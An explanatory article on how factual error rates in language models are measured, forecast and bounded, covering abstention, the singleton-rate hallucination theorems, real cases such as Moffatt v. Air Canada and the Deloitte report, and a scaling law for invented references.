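# Predictability and controllability of factual error rates in language models

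## Factual error rates, and what it means to predict or control them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about subjects such as law, medicine and history, and some of the answers are false. A factual error is a false claim about the world that a model states as true. When the model made the claim up, people also call it a hallucination or a confabulation. The rate of these errors varies widely between models, subjects and questions. Researchers who study predictability and control try to find out whether anyone can know that rate in advance, and whether anyone can set it.

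Models can be fluent and wrong at once because of how developers build them. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text that isn't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short explanation for general readers, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but the birthday follows no pattern. A model whose training text didn't include the date can still write a sentence that supplies one, and the sentence reads just as well as a true one.

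Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. Each invented a different answer, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Later stages of training reduce such fabrications, but the researchers argue that the usual tests encourage them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none. Declining to answer is called abstention, and the share of questions a model answers is its coverage.

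### Three error rates from one test

When a model can abstain, a single test yields several error rates. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 120 wrong and abstains on 180. Its accuracy is 70%, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 82%. Its overall error rate, wrong answers divided by all questions, is 12%. Its error rate among answers, wrong answers divided by questions answered, is 120 out of 820, or 14.6%. Its guess rate, wrong answers divided by all questions it did not answer correctly, is 120 out of 300, or 40%.

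For a reader who already has an answer from the model, the relevant measure is the error rate among answers. The guess rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

A second model always answers, getting 730 questions right and 270 wrong. It is more accurate than the cautious model but does worse on all three error rates. If we add two more invented models, the three error rates no longer rank the models in the same order.

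| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 700 | 120 | 180 | 70% | 12% | 14.6% | 40% |
| Always answers | 730 | 270 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Knows nearly everything, always answers | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Knows little, seldom answers | 40 | 40 | 920 | 4% | 4% | 50% | 4.2% |

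The model that seldom answers has the lowest overall error rate and the lowest guess rate in the table, but only about half of its answers are correct. Answers from the model that knows nearly everything are the most likely to be correct, even though its guess rate is the worst possible.

Real models show the same reversals. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although its overall error rate is nearly three times as high. Even the newer model was wrong slightly more often than right when it answered.

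Published hallucination rates are not always comparable, because the term is used for different rates. OpenAI's "rate of hallucination" for those two models is the overall error rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses "hallucination rate" for the guess rate, and counts partly right answers among those the model did not get right. The cautious model above has a hallucination rate of 12% by OpenAI's definition and 40% by the firm's. A model can also have a low guess rate without much factual knowledge. For example, the firm's list of the lowest rates includes LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

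### What it means to predict an error rate

People use "predictable" for three separate tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

A developer may want to forecast a model's error rate before training it, based on its planned size, training data and computing budget, and on results from earlier models. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to such quantities. A good forecast can save the cost of training a model that would not be usable.

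A hospital or an airline has a different problem. Its model already has test scores, but it needs to forecast the model's error rate on new questions from customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar forecast for a different kind of failure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations between users and the older GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. It estimated, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same process and compared the estimates with that model's actual behavior. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

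That is close enough to plan with, but the check was an easy one. It used conversations from the same period, so it did not test what happens when users start asking about other things. Changes to the method had also made it infeasible to compare the company's earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 fairly with what happened. The rates are also for forbidden content, not factual errors. A grader can judge whether a reply is harassment from the reply alone, but needs knowledge of the world to judge whether it is true.

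The remaining task is to predict whether a particular answer, such as one about a specific drug, is likely to be false. Average accuracy does not help with this because, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out, it cannot distinguish a system that fails on known kinds of task from one that fails equally often at random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on how foggy it is, and two systems' failures depend on both. The last two systems fail in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A passenger with a map and a weather report could tell when the first four systems are safe to use, but not the last two.

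The three tasks overlap. If someone can assign an accurate probability of error to every question in a batch, the average of those probabilities gives the batch's error rate. But someone can know the batch's rate without knowing the probability of error for each question, just as a life insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

### Control and assurance

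Control means that someone sets a target error rate and the achieved rate follows it, with a known loss of coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. In an invented example, an operator sets a target of 5% errors among answers, measures 5%, and finds that coverage is 80%. When the operator lowers the target to 1%, the measured rate falls to 1% and coverage falls to 45%. The definition has to include coverage because a model that abstains on every question meets any target.

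Many useful techniques lower an error rate without controlling it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which four versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, had to clean up messy data. Zhou and colleagues trained a small separate program to estimate, before GPT-3 ran, whether it would succeed at each task, and they discarded every task with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, and these figures imply that coverage fell to about 79%. The remaining error rate of 30.8% was a result of the 1% cut-off, not a target set in advance.

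Kalai and colleagues come closer to controlling the error rate. They propose telling the model how a test will score its errors and abstentions. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They describe a model that does well across a range of such rules as having "controllable abstention". The operator uses these rules to set how confident the model must be before it answers. This controls the error rate only to the extent that the model accurately estimates its chances of being right, a property called calibration.

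Assurance is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's failures stay within stated limits in its operating envelope, meaning the users, questions, tools and conditions that the argument covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified envelope and documented evidence. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains, which they would count as a success. A change of model, prompt or tool can also invalidate tests of the old configuration. So a developer could forecast a 1% error rate and reliably achieve it in the laboratory, yet still have no assurance to offer a bank whose customers ask different questions. Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate because they require so many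 test questions.

### Why deployers care

Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. For an organisation whose customers use a model, unreliability quickly becomes a staffing problem.

Suppose a company's model gives 10,000 answers a day and its staff can correct 300 errors a day. At a known error rate of 2%, the company expects 200 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the count will seldom differ from 200 by more than about 30, so the staff can correct them all. If the company knows only that the rate is between 0.5% and 6%, it might face anywhere from 50 to 600 errors a day. Most of its current staff might be idle, or half the errors might go uncorrected. A known rate of 4% would be easier to plan for, even though 400 errors a day is more than the current staff can correct, because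 the company could hire a third more people.

The example assumes that someone finds the errors. Predicting particular errors is useful because staff who know only the rate do not know which 200 of the 10,000 answers to fix, and reading all of them may cost more than the model saves.

Small error rates also add up within a single document. If a model writes a briefing with 40 factual claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The briefing therefore has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

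The multiplication assumes that one claim being false doesn't change the chance that another is false. That assumption can easily fail. A model that confuses two people with the same name, for example, will get the birthplace, employer and degree wrong together. If the 40 claims in a briefing were always either all true or all false, only 1% of briefings would contain an error, but every claim in those briefings would be false. If no briefing ever contained more than one error, 40% of briefings would contain one. The average is 0.4 errors per briefing in every case, so a manager cannot tell from the average which situation the company is in.

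Figures from real use loosely fit this picture. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for four models, reports that 12.7% of the model o3's claims were false, with an average of 7.7 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, roughly 70% of responses would contain at least one. The chart gives 22.0%, but that counts only responses with a major error, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from clustering.

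Clustering also matters when one model checks another. If each misses 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying rates this way, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

Two public cases show the consequences of errors that reach the public. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction within days, but did not receive it.

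Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests, because the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it may not have used AI at all. The case does show that a company can be held liable for one false answer to one customer, since the ruling did not depend on how often the chatbot was wrong.

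The Deloitte case certainly involved language models. In July 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published an A$440,000 report it had commissioned from the consulting firm on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press story, reported that it contained references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had pointed out the errors.

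In a letter of 2 September to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that the errors arose when its team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running on OpenAI's models at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department that had commissioned the work, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account. Neither letter includes an estimate of how many errors the tools were likely to make or what share the reviewers were likely to catch. Without both numbers, nobody could have known how many false citations would remain in the 237-page report.

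Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm maintained its corrections did not affect the findings.

### Whether predictability should come first

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest case for treating predictability as a goal in its own right, and argues that developers should put it ahead of performance. It starts from the observation that general-purpose models have no specification. No document lists everything a chatbot should get right, so developers can't verify it the way an engineer verifies a bridge against its design load. Users don't need a chatbot to get everything right, but they do need to know where it works. The paper calls that region the "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which performance stays above a chosen level and someone can predict it to within a chosen margin. Even a fragile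 system is useful inside the envelope. The paper adds that trust, legal liability and human oversight all presuppose that someone could have foreseen a failure.

They also put a number on unpredictability. In its simplest form it is

Q = min E[(p̂ − v)²]

where v is 1 if the model's answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong, p̂ is the probability of a right answer that a predictor assigned beforehand, E is the average over all cases, and the minimum is over every predictor that fits within a fixed budget of data and computing power. The budget matters, because a pattern that a small predictor misses may be plain to a larger one. Some uncertainty survives any budget. If a model is right 70% of the time and nothing at all distinguishes the good cases from the bad, the best possible predictor assigns 0.7 every time and Q is 0.21.

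The obvious objection to the formula is that Q is zero both for a model that is always right and for one that is always wrong. The researchers concede this and recommend looking for systems that balance predictability against performance. How much performance to give up is a matter of judgement. In one contest between AI agents at navigation tasks, they suggest that a weaker but more predictable agent might be preferable to a stronger one. Rabanser and colleagues likewise prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

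That preference is sound when somebody can use the forecast to keep the system away from the cases it gets wrong, or to check its answers there. Otherwise it is hard to defend. A model that misstates one drug dose in five is dangerous even if its maker knows that rate precisely, and most patients would be better off with a model that errs at random once in a million answers. A forecast can even weaken the deployer's legal position, since liability often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If Air Canada had known that its chatbot misdescribed the refund rules in, say, 3% of conversations, Moffatt would have lost just as much money, and the airline would have found it even harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

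## Why rare facts produce errors: the mathematical lower bounds

The *Nature* article in which Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots about PGGB also contains a theorem about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate of a certain class of models, and a developer can estimate that bound by counting facts in the training text. A 2025 preprint from OpenAI contains full proofs, which assume that the training text has no false statements. Real models also copy mistakes from their sources, so they may well do worse.

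### From writing answers to judging them

The proof links writing an answer with judging whether an answer is valid, a kind of argument computer scientists call a reduction. A model that writes answers can also be used to judge them, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and answers with a high probability can be classed as valid. A calibrated model that seldom writes errors would therefore be a good judge. If nobody can judge the answers well, a calibrated model must write errors.

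For birthdays, the judging test works like this. Half of the items are true pairs of a person and a date, which turn up as often as they do in the training text. The other half pair a person with a wrong date, picked at random from the 364 available. The judge accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 and rejects it otherwise. For other subjects, the threshold is one divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The judge's error rate on this test is err_iiv, short for "is it valid", and flipping a coin would score 50%. Theorem 1 relates it to err, the model's overall error rate when it writes answers:

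err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here |V_c| is the number of valid responses to question c, and |E_c| is the number of wrong ones. "I don't know" counts as valid, so a birthday question has two valid responses and the fraction is 2/364, about half a percentage point. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the fraction is at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative. The researchers prove separate results for such questions.

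The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of answers in the training text to which the model gives a probability above the threshold and the corresponding share among answers the model writes itself.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong. One is to accept a wrong date. The judge does this only when the model gives that date a probability above 1/364, so the model writes it more than 1/364 of the time. The same date makes up only 1/728 of the judge's test for that person, because the 364 wrong dates split half of the test equally. The model's error on that date is therefore at least twice the judge's.

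Now suppose the judge rejects 30% of the true dates, or 15% of the whole test. Then 30% of the answers in the training text fall below the threshold, and if δ is zero, so do 30% of the answers the model writes. Hardly any of those can be valid, because each person has only two valid responses and any response below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364. The model's error rate is therefore at least nearly 30%, again about twice the judge's 15%.

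This bound has very little slack. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, never abstains, and gives each date a probability of 1/365. The judge rejects every date and gets 50% of the test wrong. With one valid response per question, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text, and if δ were not zero, training could reduce the penalty by scaling all the model's above-threshold probabilities up or down together. The OpenAI preprint reprints a chart showing that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, because δ compares the model with its training text at a single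 threshold. Even a model that gives every possible response the same probability meets it.

### Counting facts that appear once

Theorem 1 is hard to use directly because err_iiv is usually unknown, but the researchers can calculate a lower bound on it for facts that follow no pattern. They assume that each question's right answer is random and independent of the others, so knowing a million birthdays doesn't help predict another. If the training text never mentions a person, nothing in the training depended on that person's birthday, and we can treat it as drawn at random after training ends. The judge will then be right half the time on average, however it classifies the 365 dates. By Theorem 1, the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's 50%, so the model is wrong about practically every missing person it is asked about, unless it abstains and gives up calibration.

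The lower bound is therefore roughly the share of questions that concern people missing from the training data. Those people can't be counted directly, so the researchers estimate the share by adapting a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If you remove one example from the training text, the rest still contains the same fact unless that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is called the singleton rate, and it is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

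Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 200 people appearing once each and 100 people appearing eight times each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, even though two thirds of the people are singletons. The model need not get those 200 people wrong. The preprint's proof constructs a calibrated model that gets every birthday in the text right, even those mentioned once, and errs only on people who don't appear in the text, whose expected number can be estimated from the singletons.

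The full result, which is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* article and Theorem 2 in the preprint, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong birthdays per person and a perfectly calibrated model, so that δ is zero. With one million examples, ln N is 13.8 and the third term is 117.9/1,000, or 11.8 percentage points. After subtracting another half a point for 2/364, only 7.7% is left of the original 20%. With one hundred million examples the third term shrinks to 1.5 points and the bound is 18.0%.

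The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the minimum the singleton rate allows. The last column of the table shows the highest error rate this model could have.

| Training examples | Finite-sample correction | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the best-case construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
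| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

A 20% singleton rate gives no lower bound when there are fewer than about 330,000 examples. A specialised subject may have fewer than that, because N counts only examples of the kind of fact in question, such as mentions of birthdays, and not everything in the training text.

Having less data weakens the bound but doesn't imply that models make fewer errors. In this example, a calibrated model's true error rate is probably close to 20% in every row. The correction allows for unlucky samples, and the researchers rounded it up generously to get a simpler formula. Combining the two inequalities in their proof without rounding gives a correction of about 3.9 points at one million examples and a bound of 15.5%.

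### Which models the bound covers

The theorem applies to calibrated models of any architecture after pretraining and before any further training, when the questions come in the same proportions as in the training text. A developer with access to that text can use the theorem to compare subjects. If birthdays have a singleton rate of 20% and capital cities have one near zero, a calibrated model will make more errors about birthdays. Outsiders usually can't calculate these rates because few companies publish their training data. The bound applies to the error rate for a whole subject, so it can't be used to identify which particular answers are doubtful.

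Most people use models that have had further training, and these can avoid the lower bound. Suppose 20% of questions concern missing people, and the training text always supplies an answer. A model that abstains on exactly those questions and gets the rest right has an error rate of zero and coverage of 80%. All of its responses are above the threshold, compared with 80% of the answers in the training text, so δ is 20 points and cancels the singleton rate. This is why OpenAI can maintain that hallucinations are not inevitable. The model is uncalibrated only in the sense that it no longer imitates its training text, and its confidence in its own answers can still be perfectly accurate.

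Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to avoid errors. A model that answers "1 January" to every birthday question has a δ of almost 100 points, so the lower bound falls to zero, but the model is still wrong for 364 people in 365.

The theorem extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which applies to a model that produces statements without being asked a question and cannot abstain. The paper's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports. The older bound has a far smaller finite-sample correction, about 0.7 percentage points at one million examples, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. That ratio is tiny for lunches, but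 it is 1/364 for birthdays, so the bound drops by 82 percentage points and no longer rules anything out.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model in this older setting cannot avoid errors just by being badly calibrated. It would also have to stop producing anything new, which they measure by the innovation rate, the share of a model's statements that do not appear in its training data. If at most one in every million unseen statements is true, and nothing distinguishes it from the others, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

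That result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen truths look just like falsehoods. A model that has learned to add, for example, can produce correct sums it never saw. The innovation rate is still an attractive predictor because a developer can measure it without knowing which statements are true. Das and Srivastava found that it closely tracked the hallucination rate in toy models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. This is weak evidence about factual errors, because their judges decided only whether each output could pass as a review, not whether it was true.

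### Invented references

Kalai and Vempala recognise that their theory does not easily explain nonexistent papers, like those in the Deloitte report. Academics want people to find their work, so the title of almost every article appears many times, in other papers, on CVs and in indexes. Few references are therefore singletons, and the lower bound is close to zero. Yet models became notorious for making references up. The OpenAI preprint reports that three popular models, when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

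This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a lower bound near zero is compatible with any error rate. But something other than missing facts must be causing the errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, because even a model with many more parameters than there are articles must also use those parameters for everything else it has learned. If they are right, letting the model consult a database should reduce these errors even when the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

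Theorem 1 allows for this explanation, because err_iiv is also high when a model cannot represent the facts properly. The preprint illustrates this with trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. When a trigram model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence starting with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and its error rate over the two sentences is at least 50%, however much text it is trained on.

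Neither paper estimates how much limited capacity contributes to errors in references. Until someone can estimate this, the singleton rate poorly predicts errors on facts of this kind. A developer who relied on it would have expected models to get references right.

### An experiment with "monofacts"

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the older bound in a controlled setting. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's term for a fact that appears once in the training data. Miao and Kearns took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and copied each record a random number of times. By changing how they drew those numbers, they could produce training sets with almost no monofacts or almost only monofacts. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000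 records and had each model generate 10,000 more. They counted any generated record not in the true set as a hallucination.

As the monofact rate increased from 0% to 100%, the bigram models' hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have ended up near 100%. The bigram models could hallucinate less without violating the bound because they were not well calibrated, and their miscalibration grew with the monofact rate.

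The experiment supports the theory's qualitative prediction that more monofacts mean more errors. But when Miao and Kearns tried treating the bound as an equation, the coefficients changed considerably with the type of model, its size and the data.

They also deliberately made calibration worse by counting some training records twice, so that the model became overconfident about them. Doubling 312 records, about 6% of the corpus, halved the hallucination rate in some cases while the monofact rate stayed the same. The effect was largest where monofacts were common. It disappeared when they doubled every record, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

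Results with small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, were more mixed. Miao and Kearns trained four of them on synthetic biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Because the same repetition can increase hallucinations in a different architecture, an operator could hardly use it to set an error rate.

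The hallucination rate in these experiments covers text that a model writes unprompted, and a model can lower it by restating the facts it has seen most often. The drawback is that T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas ordinary training kept improving it slowly.

### Inevitable errors and their rate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a conclusion that sounds much stronger, that every language model must hallucinate, calibrated or not. The argument comes from the theory of computation and uses a method called diagonalization. The proof numbers all models, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions, starting from 0. It then defines the truth so that the right answer to each question differs from the answers of the model with the same number and every model before it. Model 5,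 for example, is wrong on question 5 and every question after it. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but its "truth" is a function that Xu and colleagues designed so that the models on the list would get it wrong. It does not show that models must also get facts such as birthdays or drug doses wrong. Xu and colleagues also allow exactly one right answer to each question, so a model that abstains is normally counted as hallucinating. OpenAI counts abstention as valid, so its opposite conclusion does not contradict the proof.

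For prediction, it matters more that an infinite number of errors can be a negligible share of what people ask. Suppose users ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. Model 30 is wrong on every question from number 30 onwards. If it is right on all the earlier ones, its error rate is 1/2^30, less than one in a billion. If users mostly asked questions numbered above 30, the same model would be wrong most of the time. The diagonal argument does not account for how often users ask each question, so it cannot give an error rate.

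Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a developer can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The model will still hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

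For rare facts, "enough" data may be a very large amount. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. The singleton rate is a share of all mentions, not of distinct items, so it can still fall as the collection grows, but it may fall slowly. For example, if the number of birthday mentions grew 100-fold and the number of singletons grew 40-fold, a singleton rate of 20% would drop only to 8%.

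## Scaling laws for factual errors

Scaling laws forecast a model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Many scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by the same factor. If a model with 1 billion parameters gets 20% of questions wrong and one with 10 billion gets 10% wrong, a power law through those two points predicts that a model with 100 billion will get 5% wrong. The trend may not continue, so the best test of a scaling law is how well it forecasts the performance of models that weren't used to fit it.

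Most scaling laws describe loss, a model's average penalty for predicting the next word badly across all kinds of text. Loss can keep falling while the model learns almost nothing more about a rare subject. The singleton rate concerns facts but doesn't account for model size, which Kalai and Vempala suspected was the reason for invented references. Testing their suspicion requires a formula that includes both model size and how common the subject is.

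### Asking 38 models for references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted such a formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow, such as education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. OpenAlex, a public index of research, lists about 5.9 million works on the first of these four topics and 32 on the last. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they used these counts as a stand-in for how well the data covered each topic.

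The models produced 8,913 references. The automated service SourceVerify searched for each one in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of document identifiers, and compared it with the closest match field by field. The title and the identifier each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and the venue 15% each. A field that matches earns +1, one that SourceVerify can't confirm earns 0, and one that contradicts the record earns −1. Abbreviations and partial matches earn partial credit. Fields that the model left out don't count, and a negative total becomes zero. Another model, Kimi K2, then rated each reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). Recall quality is the product of the two scores.

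If a model gives the right title, authors and journal for a real paper but the wrong year and no identifier, the first score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.60. If the paper is only partly relevant, its recall quality is 0.30.

A recall quality of 0.8 therefore does not mean an error rate of 20%. An accurate reference to a paper on a neighbouring topic scores 0.5, while a reference with the wrong year can still score 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 0.81, more than half of the shortfall came from relevance. The models also chose which references to offer. A model that knows ten famous works on education can list those ten, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do if a user chose the works.

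The lead researcher, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four researchers compared the tool's verdicts with human judgements and excluded Smith's own ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the human raters 94.4% of the time and never passed a fabricated reference as real. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper for which the language model had got at least one detail wrong. The checkers were still Smith's co-authors, but the team has released the open models' references with the verdicts on them, so outsiders can repeat the check.

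### Signal and noise

The form of the law comes from an idea about how networks store facts. A network has to store far more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the stored facts overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of all the others:

r_i = ⟨v_i, v_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨v_i, v_j⟩

Here v_i is the direction that represents fact i. The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other fact. If the directions are close to random in a space of N dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N. Smith and colleagues assume that the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. Facts that appear more often in the training data have a stronger signal, and larger models have more dimensions and so less interference.

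A model can recall the facts whose signal is above the noise, and how many there are depends on how common each fact is. In ordinary text a few things are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. From 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, the researchers estimated that the frequency of the kth most common concept is proportional to 1/k^1.23. Quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the noise. If the signal is proportional to frequency, the number of facts the model can recall then rises by a factor of 2^(1/1.23), or about 1.76. The newly recalled facts are all rarer than the ones it could recall before.

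Under these assumptions, the share of facts that a model recalls is a power of its size multiplied by a power of the topic's frequency, so the logarithm of that share is a simple sum. A logistic function then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic.

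Smith and colleagues describe this as a motivation, not a derivation, and they chose the logistic function because it is convenient and bounded. Their data can't separately test the assumptions about signal, dimensions and frequency, because only the combined effect is visible. S is also awkward because a topic with more papers gets more text but also has more papers to remember. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence for superposition in particular. Almost any theory in which larger models and more common topics both reduce errors would produce a similar curve.

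The theory predicts that larger models should recall more obscure papers, and this prediction could be checked separately. Among the references that SourceVerify matched to real papers, the median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

### The fitted formula

To fit the formula, the researchers used 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every word. The models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and came from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. With 24 topics each, they supplied 384 scores. The result was

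quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

The paper describes P only as the parameter count, but the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions. Entering 8,000,000,000 instead of 8 for an 8-billion-parameter model gives a nearly perfect score on every topic.

For climate change, which has about 1,200,000 works, the calculation with P = 8 is 1.48 × 0.903 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 = −1.06. The logistic function converts this to 0.26. The same steps give the other three predictions.

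| Model size | Climate change (1,200,000 works) | Preventing rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The larger model does only slightly better on the rare topic than the smaller one does on climate change. Even so, model size has a much stronger effect than topic frequency in this formula. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the sum as much as a 1,650-fold increase in the number of works.

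The curve has three parts. At the bottom, which the researchers call the floor, models fill in a template for references more than they misremember them. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. In the middle, on the ramp, quality rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and many references are to real papers but have some details wrong. At the top, on the ceiling, models already recall most of what the task requires, so further growth adds little. The best closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81.

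The share of references that SourceVerify fully verified is easier to interpret than the quality score. It was 30% for Llama 8B, 63% for Llama 70B and 72% for Llama 405B. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then to 13%.

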